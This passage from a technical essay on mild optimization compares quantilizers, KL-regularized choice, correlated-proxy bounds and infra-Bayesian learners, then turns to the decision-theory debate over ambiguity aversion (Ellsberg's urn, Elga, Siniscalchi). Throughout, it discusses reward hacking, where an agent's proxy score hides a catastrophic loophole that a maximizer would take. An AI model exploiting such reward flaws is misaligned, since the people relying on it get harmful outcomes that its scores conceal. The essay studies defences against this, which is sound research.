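where the cut-off *b* depends on *e*. At *k* = 1 the exponent is 0, so all options above the cut-off have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor, as in a quantilizer. At *k* = 2 the factor grows in proportion to how far an option's score exceeds the cut-off. As *k* increases, the rule favours the very best scores more and more strongly, and in the limit it maximizes the proxy among options with some reference probability. The limiting belief is that no such option is off by more than *e*. In the worst case every score is then too high by the same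 amount, and the top option is still on top.

So planning for the worst does not by itself make an agent soft. The agent has to spread its choices when the guarantee covers only average error, because errors could still be large in rare places. If the guarantee covers each option separately, the agent has no reason to spread its choices.

How well the agent does also depends heavily on how it summarizes its errors, even if each summary is accurate. In the example, the loophole produces a root-mean-square error of about 3.48. An agent that knew only this figure would use the *k* = 2 rule with a cut-off of about 1.1 and average 4.55, compared with 4.29 for copying the reference distribution. The agent that knew the plain average error got 6.92, so that summary is more useful here.

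Some recent work on reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting flaws in its reward function, starts from correlation instead. Measure U and V under the reference distribution, shift and rescale each to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let *r* be their correlation. Then V equals *r*U plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with U and has a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). An inequality much like the earlier one gives

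$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V] \ge r\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,p)}, \qquad \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,p) = \sum_a p(a)\Big(\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)} - 1\Big)^2$$

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses this χ² divergence to penalize departures from a reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) drops the penalty and searches directly for the policy whose worst-case reward is highest across all reward functions with a given correlation with the proxy and a fixed mean and standard deviation.

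Even a low correlation *r* between U and V can be informative. In the example, *r* is only about 0.2, although 999 of the 1,000 scores are exactly right. If the agent multiplies each plan's reference probability by 1 + *t*U, with U rescaled as above, its average V rises by exactly *tr* standard deviations of V, regardless of which scores are wrong. The largest *t* that makes no probability negative is about 3, which raises the average V from 4.29 to 6.39 without any worst-case reasoning. But the agent needs an accurate estimate of *r*, and it would have estimated 1 from a sample of plans that missed the loophole.

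All these guarantees depend on the reference distribution covering what the agent might do. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* points out that its constraints are vacuous for actions the reference policy never takes. The average-error belief likewise places no limit on the true value of an option with no reference probability, so the worst-case planner never chooses it, however good it looks.

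### The adversary behind the KL penalty

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derive a worst case for KL-regularized choice. They describe a game between the agent and an imagined adversary who changes the rewards. The agent picks a distribution π, and the adversary then lowers the score of each option *a* by an amount Δ(*a*), which can be negative. With β as the price of departing from the reference distribution, the adversary may use any changes that satisfy

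$$\sum_a p(a)\, e^{\Delta(a)/\beta} \le 1$$

(Brekelmans and colleagues write this price as 1/β.) The worst changes the adversary can make are

$$\Delta(a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}$$

They meet the limit exactly, because the terms of the sum become π(*a*), and these add up to 1. Their average under π is β times the KL divergence. No other permitted changes can cost the agent more, since for any of them

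$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \frac{p(a)\, e^{\Delta(a)/\beta}}{\pi(a)}\right] \le \beta \log \sum_a p(a)\, e^{\Delta(a)/\beta} \le 0$$

where the first inequality holds because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. So the score that a KL-regularized agent maximizes, average U minus the penalty, is exactly its worst-case average V against this adversary.

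The adversary must pair every reduction in reward with increases elsewhere, and the allowance a reduction uses grows exponentially with its size. Brekelmans and colleagues show the trade-off in a small grid world, where an agent gets 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. On the square beside the goal, the worst-case changes lower the reward for moving to the goal and raise it for moving towards the water. An agent with a high β is robust to large changes like these but gets a lower regularized score. An agent with a low β heads almost straight for the pill.

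In the thousand-plan example with β = 1, the worst case takes 4.1 points from the top plan and 2.1 from each plan that scores 8, and it adds 1.9 to each plan that scores 4. Every plan is then worth 5.9. Game theorists call this an indifference condition, because against the adversary's best strategy the agent does equally well whichever option it draws.

The real loophole subtracts 110 points, far more than this adversary could. At β = 1, its term in the sum would be about 6 × 10⁴⁴, while the whole sum is limited to 1. KL-regularized choice therefore guarantees a worst case of 5.9 only against the errors it was built for, and its true average in the example is about 1.0. At β = 2, the guarantee is 5.0 and the true average is about 4.5.

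Under the constraint, a plan with a reference probability of 1 in 1,000 can be overrated by at most 6.9β. To cover a 110-point error, β would have to be about 16, and at that value the rule averages 4.35, hardly better than copying the reference distribution. The KL penalty is therefore a poor fit when the concern is rare catastrophes, and the quantilizer's flat cap is much better. If the proxy's errors are modest and widespread, the penalty makes more sense, because it lets the agent favour higher scores gradually.

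It is also easy to find an adversarial reading of a policy. Brekelmans and colleagues find worst-case changes for any randomized policy, even a bad one, and a different penalty gives different changes for the same policy. That a rule is the right answer to some adversary is therefore weak evidence for the rule. A defender has to explain why the agent should worry about that particular set of errors.

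### Would anyone believe only this?

Someone who holds the average-error belief is sure that U is off by at most 0.11 on average but has no view on whether a plan scoring 10 is more suspect than a plan scoring 4. Few people who know about Goodhart's law are in that position.

Extra knowledge can change the best rule. Suppose the agent also learns that no plan is overrated by more than 3 points. Choosing the top plan now guarantees 7, while quantilizing with *q* = 0.1 still guarantees only 6.92. If the agent learns that the plans scoring 8 are sound, it should take one of them, as critics of soft choice would expect.

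One reply uses the distinction between ordinary uncertainty and Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026). An agent could have Knightian uncertainty about where the errors are and still have evidence about their average size. On this view, it should use whatever it knows to shrink the set of candidates, then plan for the worst of those that remain. Its choices stay soft as long as its knowledge doesn't rule out rare, large errors, which could be a long time. This doesn't settle whether planning for the worst is rational in such cases.

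Evidence that the average error is small is harder to get than it looks. Suppose people check 500 plans drawn from the reference distribution against their real outcomes. There is a 61% chance that they miss the loophole and find no errors. If they then conclude that *e* is below 0.002, the agent will maximize the proxy under the rule and get −100. They would need to check about 3,000 plans for a 95% chance of finding the loophole, and finding it would mean carrying it out.

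The belief also has to be about the size of errors, regardless of their direction. Experience of ordinary behaviour mostly supports a weaker claim, that hidden harms and benefits roughly balance. Suppose one of the plans scoring 4 has a hidden benefit of 10,000 and the top plan has a hidden harm of 10,000. A random draw from the reference distribution is still worth 4.40 on average, and a long enough record of such draws would look fine. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would exclude the plan with the hidden benefit and make the one with the hidden harm ten times as likely, which lowers the average to about −92. If people's actions have large and unforeseeable effects in both directions, only copying the reference distribution is sure to preserve the balance.

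### Whether anything plays the adversary

In the worst-case calculation, the candidate for V depends on the agent's rule. If the agent always picks the same plan, the error is at that plan. But V doesn't usually change in response to the agent's choice. Suppose instead that exactly one of the 1,000 plans is overrated by 110 points, and each plan is equally likely to be the overrated one. Each plan's expected value is then 0.11 below its proxy score, so the proxy maximizer expects 9.89 and the quantilizer only 7.91.

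A Bayesian would accept the quantilizer under one average belief. With *e* = 0.11, this belief gives an expected V of 6.92 for each of the top 100 plans and 4 for each of the others, which is the least favourable estimate that fits the average error. The quantilizer gets 6.92, and nothing does better. However, the agent could also take any one of the 100 plans and expect the same. The critics already allowed for this kind of tie, in which a soft rule is simply one way of maximizing. Only an agent that considers the whole set of candidates has a strict reason to draw at random.

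Searching for high scores can have some of the same effect as the adversary, because it makes errors that inflate the score far more common among the plans it finds. A proxy maximizer can therefore end up with something close to the worst case, even though nobody is working against it.

The resemblance is incomplete, because selection on the proxy concentrates errors among high-scoring plans, not at whichever plan the agent favours. If the agent takes one of the 99 plans that score 8, selection makes an error no more likely there than at the other 98. The worst-case planner rates that choice at −102, but a more sensible estimate would be near 8. Selection is therefore a good reason to stop short of the top score, but it hardly explains why the agent should then choose by lottery.

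Choosing by lottery makes more sense when others can observe the agent and respond. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that manages a portfolio while other traders study its past behaviour and try to profit at its expense. Here the environment responds to the agent's rule, so the agent can expect to be exploited where it is most predictable.

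### A geometric average in place of the minimum

A worst-case rule lets one extreme candidate decide everything, and a weighted average lets the true function be outvoted. A geometric average sits between the two. Give each candidate *V*ᵢ a weight *w*ᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, set the zero point so that no value is negative, and score a lottery π by

$$\prod_i \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V_i]\big)^{w_i}$$

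This differs from Demski's proposal to multiply ratings of individual plans, because each candidate rates the lottery as a whole. Economists use the same formula for bargaining between people with different preferences.

Take the earlier example of outvoting, in which V had a weight of 0.4 and rated plans A and B at 10 and 0, while three rivals with 0.2 each rated them 3 and 10. If the agent takes A with probability *x*, its geometric score is

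$$(10x)^{0.4}\,(10 - 7x)^{0.6}$$

which is highest at *x* = 4/7. The agent therefore takes A about 57% of the time. This lottery is worth 5.7 under V and 6 under each rival, for a score of 5.9, compared with 4.9 for A alone and 0 for B. If plan C is also available, which everyone rates at 7, the agent simply takes C. It randomizes only when it lacks a good compromise.

There is a worst case behind this rule as well, and it concerns the scales of the candidates. Let the adversary multiply each *V*ᵢ by a positive number λᵢ, subject to the condition that the λᵢ, each raised to the power *w*ᵢ, multiply to 1. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric averages gives

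$$\sum_i w_i \lambda_i\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V_i] \;\ge\; \prod_i \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V_i]\big)^{w_i}$$

with equality when the adversary rescales the candidates so that they all give the lottery the same value. An agent that uses the geometric average is acting as if it had probabilities for the candidates but didn't know how to compare their units.

The Bayesian mixture does depend on those units, which is why a slight rescaling could send Armstrong's robot right instead of left. Rescaling doesn't affect the geometric average, under which a robot that has to choose one square permanently goes left with a probability of 50.1%. This defence of softness doesn't require Knightian uncertainty about which candidate is correct. But the agent still needs a weighted list of candidates, and the result depends on each candidate's zero point.

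### Learning when no hypothesis is exact

The theory of infrafunctions grew out of infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020. An infrafunction is a set of utility functions, whereas the original theory uses sets of probability distributions. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) calls a closed convex set of probability distributions a credal set and has the agent apply the maxmin rule to it. Convexity means that the set includes all mixtures of its members. Including them doesn't change the agent's choices, because expected reward under a mixture is never lower than under the worst distribution in it. If a credal set has only one member, the rule is ordinary expected reward maximization.

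The main attraction is that a hypothesis can be true without being complete. The earlier agent became practically certain of a 60% success rate when the true rate was 50%, so it kept taking a worthless gamble. We can give it the hypothesis that the rate is between 45% and 65%, possibly changing from trial to trial. This hypothesis is true, and the gamble is worth −1 in its worst case, so the agent takes the safe alternative worth 1.

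Appel and Kosoy study how well an agent can learn with such hypotheses. On each round, the agent picks an action, and its environment may use any distribution that the true hypothesis permits, including one that depends on the agent's history. The agent's regret is its total shortfall against what it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. In a robust version of linear bandits, a standard class of repeated-choice problems, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

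Such an agent need not be as pessimistic as the worst-case rule suggests. Its average reward must come close to the best guarantee offered by any true hypothesis on its list. If the gamble's success rate always stays between 57% and 63%, and the list includes that narrower hypothesis, the agent must learn to get about 1.4 per round, which is more than the safe alternative yields. But at least one hypothesis on the list must still be true, so this weakens the realizability assumption without removing it.

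These agents are also starting to look buildable, at least on a small scale. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a special case in which the learner runs in polynomial time and regret still grows at about the square-root rate. The learner doesn't have to discover the full true hypothesis, because it can ignore possibilities that the environment never uses. Several slight generalizations are NP-hard, so they almost certainly have no efficient algorithm. Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for simple problems with a finite number of outcomes. It had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in an environment with Knightian uncertainty, and it behaves like an ordinary Bayesian when none of its uncertainty is Knightian.

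These results are indirectly relevant to mild optimization. In both papers on regret, the agent knows its reward function and is uncertain only about how the world will respond. If that function is a flawed proxy, the guarantees hold for U but not for V. The learners aren't particularly soft either. Kosoy and Pathak describe a simple version that repeatedly picks the one action with the best worst case on its current estimates and plays it for a whole block of rounds. Deriving a quantilizer from the theory still requires adding the belief that U is accurate on average under a reference distribution and could be badly wrong anywhere else.

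## Whether it is rational to avoid unknown probabilities

The worst-case results show that softness follows from certain beliefs if the agent ranks its options by their lowest expected value. Because the results assume this ranking rule, they can't be used to defend it against someone who thinks it is a mistake. Economists and philosophers have argued about the rule for more than sixty years, mostly using examples about drawing balls from an urn.

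### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player bets on the colour of a ball drawn from the urn, and a correct bet wins a prize worth 10 points of utility. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg asked which bets a reasonable player would choose, first between red and black, and then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow".

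| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 3.33 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 3.33 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 6.67 |

Most people pick red over black, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Each time they take the bet whose chances they know. No assignment of probabilities to the colours can justify both choices. If red is more probable than black, then "red or yellow" must also be more probable than "black or yellow".

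The choices break the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which Leonard Savage derived expected utility maximization in 1954. According to this principle, if two options have the same result in some event, that result should not affect which of them the agent prefers. The bets on red and on black both lose if the ball is yellow, and the two combined bets both win. Nothing else changes between the pairs, so anyone who prefers red should also prefer "red or yellow". (When Ellsberg tried the bets on Savage, Savage violated the principle too, and stood by those choices on reflection.)

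Gilboa and Schmeidler built a formal theory around this reluctance in 1989. Their agent has a set *C* of probability distributions instead of a single one, and it values an option *f* by

$$J(f) = \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]$$

This is the maxmin rule applied to probabilities. If *C* contains every possible mix of black and yellow, the rule gives the values in the table, and the usual choices follow. It is less pessimistic than choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, which would leave the player indifferent because all four bets can win nothing. A player who considers only mixes with between 20 and 40 black balls would still make the usual choices.

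Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences fit this formula exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Most of these are close to the standard ones, but one, uncertainty aversion, is a taste for hedging: an agent that is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much. The bets on black and on yellow are each worth 0 to the maxmin player. Half of each pays 5 points unless the ball is red, so it is worth 3.33 whatever the urn contains. (Howard Raiffa suggested that a coin toss could provide the same hedge.)

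### A plan that does not survive the news

The theorem gives the maxmin rule the same kind of foundation that Savage's theorem gives expected utility, but this supports the rule only if the axioms are good. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd. They worked through the details in a 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, using an urn like Ellsberg's.

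A problem arises when information arrives between two decisions. Suppose the player wins if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the player learns this and then bets on red or black. Beforehand, the best plan is to bet on black, because the player then wins if the ball is either black or yellow, which guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning. Planning to bet on red guarantees only a 1/3 chance.

Now the player learns that the ball is not yellow. If *b* is the original probability of black, which may be anything from 0 to 2/3, Bayes' rule gives

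$$P(\text{red} \mid \text{not yellow}) = \frac{1/3}{1/3 + b}$$

Once the player learns that the ball is not yellow, the probability of red lies between 1/3 and 1, so the probability of black lies between 0 and 2/3. The bet on red now has at least a 1/3 chance of winning, while the bet on black has no guaranteed chance, so the player switches to red and abandons the plan. Yellow had been a hedge because each of the 60 balls of unknown color was either black or yellow, and ruling out yellow removed that hedge.

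A player who doesn't foresee the switch can end up paying for nothing. Suppose this game costs 1 point to play, while an ordinary bet on "red or yellow" is free. The player pays, expecting a guaranteed 6.67 − 1 = 5.67 points, then switches to red and gets 9 points if the ball is red or yellow and loses 1 if it is black. The free bet would have paid 10 or 0 in the same cases, so the player is 1 point worse off whatever the colour.

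A more sophisticated player foresees the switch and would rather not hear the news. Without it, the player can bet on "black or yellow", which guarantees 6.67 points, but after hearing it the player will end up with "red or yellow", which guarantees only 3.33. The player would therefore give up as many as 3.33 points to avoid hearing the news.

A player could instead stick to its original plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that sunk costs will then affect its choice. Suppose it can pay 3 points in advance to make a yellow ball pay 10 instead of nothing. Paying and later betting on black guarantees 3.67, while not paying and betting on red guarantees 3.33, so the player pays and plans to bet on black. If the price is 4, it doesn't pay and plans to bet on red. Once the player learns that the ball isn't yellow, any payment has already been made, and the choice between red and black is the same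 in both cases. Yet the player bets on black if it has paid and on red if it hasn't.

Anyone who calls the usual choices a mistake has to explain why they are so common. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people are misapplying a sensible suspicion of bets with unknown chances. In ordinary life, whoever offers such a bet may know more than you do or be able to rig the odds. They cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy in which 96% of the subjects who could correctly combine the probabilities in a two-stage lottery were indifferent to ambiguity. Of those who could not, 95% avoided it. This counts against the view that the choices reflect careful reasoning. The economist Marciano Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, finds it hard to believe that most subjects across so many countries and backgrounds are making this error, and notes that some experiments tried to control for it.

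### Two bets and a sure gain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues against imprecise probabilities with a case in which no news arrives, so the objection doesn't depend on news. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Many philosophers would say that such odd evidence supports only a range of probabilities that the next object will be toothpaste, perhaps 10% to 80%.

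Let *H* be a claim with that range. The agent knows that it will be offered two bets in quick succession:

- Bet A loses \$10 if *H* is true and wins \$15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins \$15 if *H* is true and loses \$10 if it is false.

Taking both bets guarantees \$5. An agent with a single probability for *H* will always take at least one, since it accepts A if the probability is below 60% and B if it is above 40%. An agent with the range 10% to 80% may reject both, because when each bet is judged separately, the lowest expected value is −\$5 for A and −\$7.50 for B. It then passes up a guaranteed \$5, which Elga considers plainly irrational.

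Elga looks at several ways to block this result and rejects each of them. If turning down A narrowed the agent's range for *H*, then choosing to wear a raincoat could make a person confident of rain. If the agent had to plan on taking B after rejecting A, it would have to treat B differently because of a past choice that no longer affects its money. If it used the midpoint of the range, it would value a \$100 ticket on *H* at exactly \$45, and the range would have lost its point. (Elga later accepted that the midpoint rule can even lead to bets that no agent with precise probabilities would make.)

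Elga lists the maxmin rule among those that allow an agent to reject both bets, but a maxmin agent that looks ahead will take both. If it has accepted A, it will also take B, because adding B turns a lowest expected value of −\$5 into a certain \$5. If it has rejected A, it will also reject B and end up with nothing, so it accepts A. It doesn't need a special plan, because holding A changes what B is worth to it. Without advance notice of B, however, it would turn down A and then B, which an agent with a precise probability never does. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, likewise argue against Elga that agents with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also rejects Elga's conclusion.

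Looking ahead helps less under a more permissive rule, which lets an agent choose any option unless another is better under every distribution in its set. Even after accepting A, such an agent may decline B, so it has no firm reason to accept A. DiGiovanni relies on this kind of incomparability to claim that unawareness leaves altruists with no grounds for preferring any action. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *subjective probabilities should be sharp*, endorses Elga's conclusion and dismisses DiGiovanni's claim for that reason. The post's objection is fair against views that stop at incomparability, but it does not apply to an agent that goes on to use maxmin.

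Elga's thesis also applies only to perfectly rational agents. In a footnote, he allows that Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory may describe how a non-ideal agent should act on imprecise beliefs, and he does not object to it on that reading. Softness derived from such a theory could be good advice for real agents and still be a stopgap, because a perfectly rational agent would not need it.

### Beliefs that the evidence does not support

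Defenders of ambiguity aversion can ask where a precise probability is supposed to come from. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) gives the example of a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites", when you have no idea what either word means. The probability that all cydophines are abordites is 50% if you treat true and false as equally likely, but 25% if you assign equal probability to the four ways the classes could be related: the first includes the second, the second includes the first, they partly overlap, or they are disjoint. Savage's axioms require some number but provide no way to choose it.

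The axioms also allow terrible beliefs. A smoker can satisfy them while starting out certain that smoking is harmless and never changing that belief. Gilboa and colleagues compare the axioms to the rule of treating equals equally, which a person could follow by being equally cruel to everyone. They think rational beliefs also need support from evidence, and that this requirement can conflict with coherence. When it does, no choice may be perfectly rational, and the agent has to compromise.

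Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a health official deciding whether to give all babies a vaccine that prevents some deaths and causes others, with unknown probabilities. The official could make up probabilities and maximize expected utility, but they consider two alternatives more defensible. The official could follow a default, such as common medical practice, unless there is good reason to depart from it, or could compare the options by their worst cases (maxmin). They concede that defaults favor the status quo and that maxmin violates the sure-thing principle.

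The thousand-plan example contains the same difficulty. The maximizer takes the top plan if the probability of a loophole is below 1.8% and a safer plan if it is above. If the evidence is too weak to distinguish 1% from 3%, whether the agent risks losing 100 points depends on an arbitrary number. The maxmin agent needs a set of probabilities instead. A range is easier to defend than a single number, but somebody has to choose its limits, and they can be just as arbitrary. If the set runs from 0 to 1.7%, the agent takes the top plan, and if it runs to 1.9%, it doesn't. On this point, Al-Najjar and Weinstein seem right to complain that the theory replaces one subjective prior with a whole set of them.

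Adding another layer of probabilities does not help much, as the AISC team suspected. In *Cautiousness*, Compte and Postlewaite (2012) describe a decision maker named Tom, who works out the best prior he can, still feels it is little more than a guess, and has no reason to trust a prior over priors more than the first one. Their formal example is the shrinkage that Smith and Winkler recommend for the optimizer's curse. If the agent is unsure of the mean it should shrink towards, the standard model gives it a noisy signal of that mean, and the agent must then know precisely how noisy the signal is.

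Compte and Postlewaite prefer to give the agent a short list of plausible rules and ask which would serve it best, which can be a cautious one. But if the list contained every possible rule, the agent would behave as if it knew the true distribution, and caution for its own sake would disappear. This argument supports restraint in agents with few rules to choose from, but doesn't apply to the critics' ideal agent.

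### What consistency costs

Siniscalchi agrees that a player who doesn't foresee the switch, and so ends up worse off whatever the colour, is irrational, but denies that the other examples reveal irrationality. The dispute involves three attractive things:

- freedom to have any attitude to ambiguity, including the usual one in Ellsberg's urn;
- dynamic consistency, or carrying out later the plan one judged best earlier;
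- consequentialism, or judging a choice only by what can still happen.

Nobody can fully combine dynamic consistency, consequentialism and Ellsberg's choices, but any two are compatible. Al-Najjar and Weinstein insist on the first two, which rules out Ellsberg's choices. Siniscalchi regards this as a preference of theirs that no higher standard of rationality supports.

Siniscalchi makes a stronger point about the refusal of free information. Hearing whether the ball is yellow informs the player but also changes how it will later choose, so it can no longer commit to a plan. If it could commit, more information would never hurt. Siniscalchi shows this by altering the game so that, without the news, the player can choose only "red or yellow", worth 3.33, or black, worth 0. With the news, a player who can commit could bet on black if the ball isn't yellow and on yellow if it is, which guarantees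 6.67 and makes the information worth 3.33. A player who can't commit will switch from black to red and end up with 3.33, the same as without the news.

This makes the refusal understandable, but someone choosing a decision rule may still want one that doesn't create the problem. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may throw away cigarettes to resist a craving, but object that the player's reasoning about an urn is not a craving and can be revised. Siniscalchi answers that the player has already reconsidered and kept its preferences. So they disagree about what a reflective player would do, which no calculation will settle.

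Other theorists have tried to restore dynamic consistency by changing how the agent updates. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff let the agent discard any distributions that would make it abandon its plan. In the original game, the player drops every mix with fewer than 15 black balls. Once yellow is ruled out, black and red each have a lowest chance of 1/3, so the player can still bet on black. But the player has no evidence against the mixes it dropped. If a yellow ball had paid nothing, the player would have planned to bet on red and kept every mix.

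Siniscalchi shares the unease about this method and gives a starker case, an urn with 30 red balls and at most 30 black ones. If yellow would have paid a prize and the player planned to bet on black, one of the updating rules makes the player drop every mix except 30 of each colour on hearing that the ball isn't yellow, and so treat red and black as an even bet with known odds. If yellow would have paid nothing, the player treats the same bet as ambiguous, so whether it thinks it knows the odds depends on a prize it can no longer win.

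Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead restrict the sets of distributions to those that fit the information the agent will receive. The urn causes no problem if the player will learn whether the ball is red. If the player will learn whether the ball is yellow, the set must also include distributions that give red a probability of 1/9, even though the player knows that a third of the balls are red.

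In reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* contends that many of their objections don't apply to newer models of ambiguity. Nehring, also replying, proposes that rational choice under ambiguity should aim at robustness, which depends on the context and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. On this view, ambiguity aversion is only a "semi-rational response" that appears when someone insists on consistency anyway. Both replies leave room for caution, but Nehring's gives little support to maxmin as a general rule.

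### From the urn to the proxy

The urn's unknown mix corresponds to the unknown gap between U and V, since in both cases the agent knows a total but not how it is divided. The urn has 60 black and yellow balls, and the thousand plans in the example, with an average error of at most 0.11, contain at most 110 points of error. A bet on black depends on how the balls are divided, but a bet on "black or yellow" does not. Similarly, a single plan that scores 8 might carry all 110 points of error and be worth −102, while a draw from the top hundred guarantees an expected value of at least 6.92. Worst-case quantilizing is thus the same kind of hedge as Ellsberg's combined bet, but it rests on weaker evidence, because the agent has to estimate its average error while the player knows there are 60 such balls.

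The quantilizer also combines the health official's two solutions, and it has the faults of both. It uses its reference distribution as a default and a worst-case calculation to determine how far to depart from that default.

The worst-case planner can't claim that its choice is better on every reasonable view. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative under every distribution in the agent's set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high. The agent has not ruled out that V equals U, in which case maximizing yields 10 and quantilizing with *q* = 0.1 yields 8.02. Soft choices like quantilizing can therefore be rational only in the subjective sense.

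The same reversal happens here. Suppose the agent draws one of the top hundred plans and sees that it is number 57. Taken alone, plan 57 has a worst case of −102, while a new draw still guarantees 6.92. So the agent wants to draw again, and will want to after every draw. Like the player who pays to stay ignorant, it would value a device that carried out the drawn plan before it could see which plan it was. A repair like Hanany and Klibanoff's would make the agent dismiss the possibility that plan 57 is the loophole just because it drew plan 57, even though the draw is no evidence about which plan is the loophole.

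Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation of Ellsberg's choices also has a counterpart in searching for plans. They remark that being offered a gamble "tends to be bad news", because the person offering it may know something the other person doesn't. When a plan ranks first in a search, that is bad news because overestimated plans are more likely to rank first. But an agent can treat both as ordinary evidence and lower its estimates, so neither supports a separate aversion to ambiguity. This is the critics' original argument, and the defender has to answer that the agent doesn't know how far to lower its estimates.

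### Doubt about states and doubt about options

The parallel breaks down over how choices spread out, and a theory from macroeconomics shows where. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent consider an agent that has one best guess, *P*₀, about the state of the world but suspects that it is somewhat wrong. The agent imagines an adversary who may replace *P*₀ with another distribution at a price θ per unit of divergence. It values option *a*, which yields *u*(*a*, *s*) in state *s*, by

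$$\min_P \big\{ \mathbb{E}_P[u(a,s)] + \theta\, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0) \big\} = -\theta \log \sum_s P_0(s)\, e^{-u(a,s)/\theta}$$

These are called multiplier preferences. A very large θ gives ordinary expected utility, and a smaller θ makes the agent more cautious.

Suppose the agent's best guess is that the top plan has a 1% chance of being a loophole worth −100. An expected utility maximizer takes this plan because its expected value is 8.90, while a sound plan is worth 8. With θ = 50, the adversary raises the chance of a loophole to about 8.4%, and the top plan's value, including the adversary's penalty, falls to 6.1, so the agent takes a sound plan instead. This choice is cautious, but the agent still scores each plan and takes one of the best, so it doesn't need a lottery.

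KL-regularized choice involves almost the same formula turned upside down:

$$\max_\pi \big\{ \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) \big\} = \beta \log \sum_a p(a)\, e^{U(a)/\beta}$$

The resemblance between multiplier preferences and KL-regularized choice does not make one a justification for the other, because they penalize different divergences. Multiplier preferences penalize the adversary for the divergence between two sets of beliefs about the world, while KL-regularized choice penalizes the agent for the divergence between its own behaviour and the reference distribution. Brekelmans and colleagues interpret the KL-regularized agent as spreading its choices to protect itself from an adversary who can alter each option's score separately. With β = 1, this agent even leaves about 13% of its probability on plans that score only 4.

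Multiplier preferences can favour a lottery if the adversary has to fix the distribution before the draw. In the example with θ = 50, taking the top plan about 28% of the time and a sound plan otherwise is worth 8.14, slightly more than 8. The lottery helps because the two kinds of plan do well in different states. The agent gains nothing by randomizing among the 99 sound plans, because in any given state they all do equally well.

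Even under the maxmin rule, an agent should spread probability over several plans only if it has certain kinds of doubt. Suppose the agent considers just two possibilities: that U is correct, or that every plan scoring above 9 is really worth −100. The maxmin choice is then any one plan that scores 8, which guarantees 8, and giving the top plan any probability lowers the guarantee. So even if ambiguity aversion is rational, it may follow only that the agent should stop short of the highest score. To justify a quantilizer, one must also show that the agent can't rule out a large error at whichever single plan it chooses.

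## Whether it can be rational to choose at random

A worst-case planner that can't locate the error prefers a lottery over the top hundred plans to any single plan in it. An expected utility maximizer never prefers a lottery to every plan in it. Icard (2021), in *Why Be Random?*, describes a driver who wants to run a stop sign at an empty intersection but worries that a patrol officer may be watching, and asks whether the driver could ever have a good reason to decide by tossing a coin.

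### Mixtures and their parts

Suppose a rule π picks option *a* with probability π(*a*), and let *m* be the highest expected true utility of any single option. If the draw affects nothing except which option the agent takes, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi] = \sum_a \pi(a)\, \mathbb{E}[V \mid a] \;\le\; \sum_a \pi(a)\, m = m$$

The expected value of a random choice equals *m*, the value of the best option, only if every option the rule might draw is worth *m*. A maximizer may toss a coin to break a tie, but any other way of breaking it would do just as well. Icard gives a more general version of this argument for every convex measure of value, meaning one that never rates a mixture above the average rating of its parts. Anyone who thinks a lottery can be strictly better than every option in it has to use a measure that isn't convex.

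Under the independence axiom, an agent that likes *f* at least as much as *g* should still do so after both are mixed with a third option *h* in the same proportion. Letting *h* be *f* or *g* gives a weaker principle called betweenness, under which a mixture of two options never ranks above the better one or below the worse one. Betweenness rules out a strict preference for randomizing, and some economic theories keep it while giving up independence. Ambiguity aversion conflicts with betweenness. Bade (2022), in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, defines a strictly ambiguity-averse agent as one that sometimes rates two options equally and a mixture of them higher.

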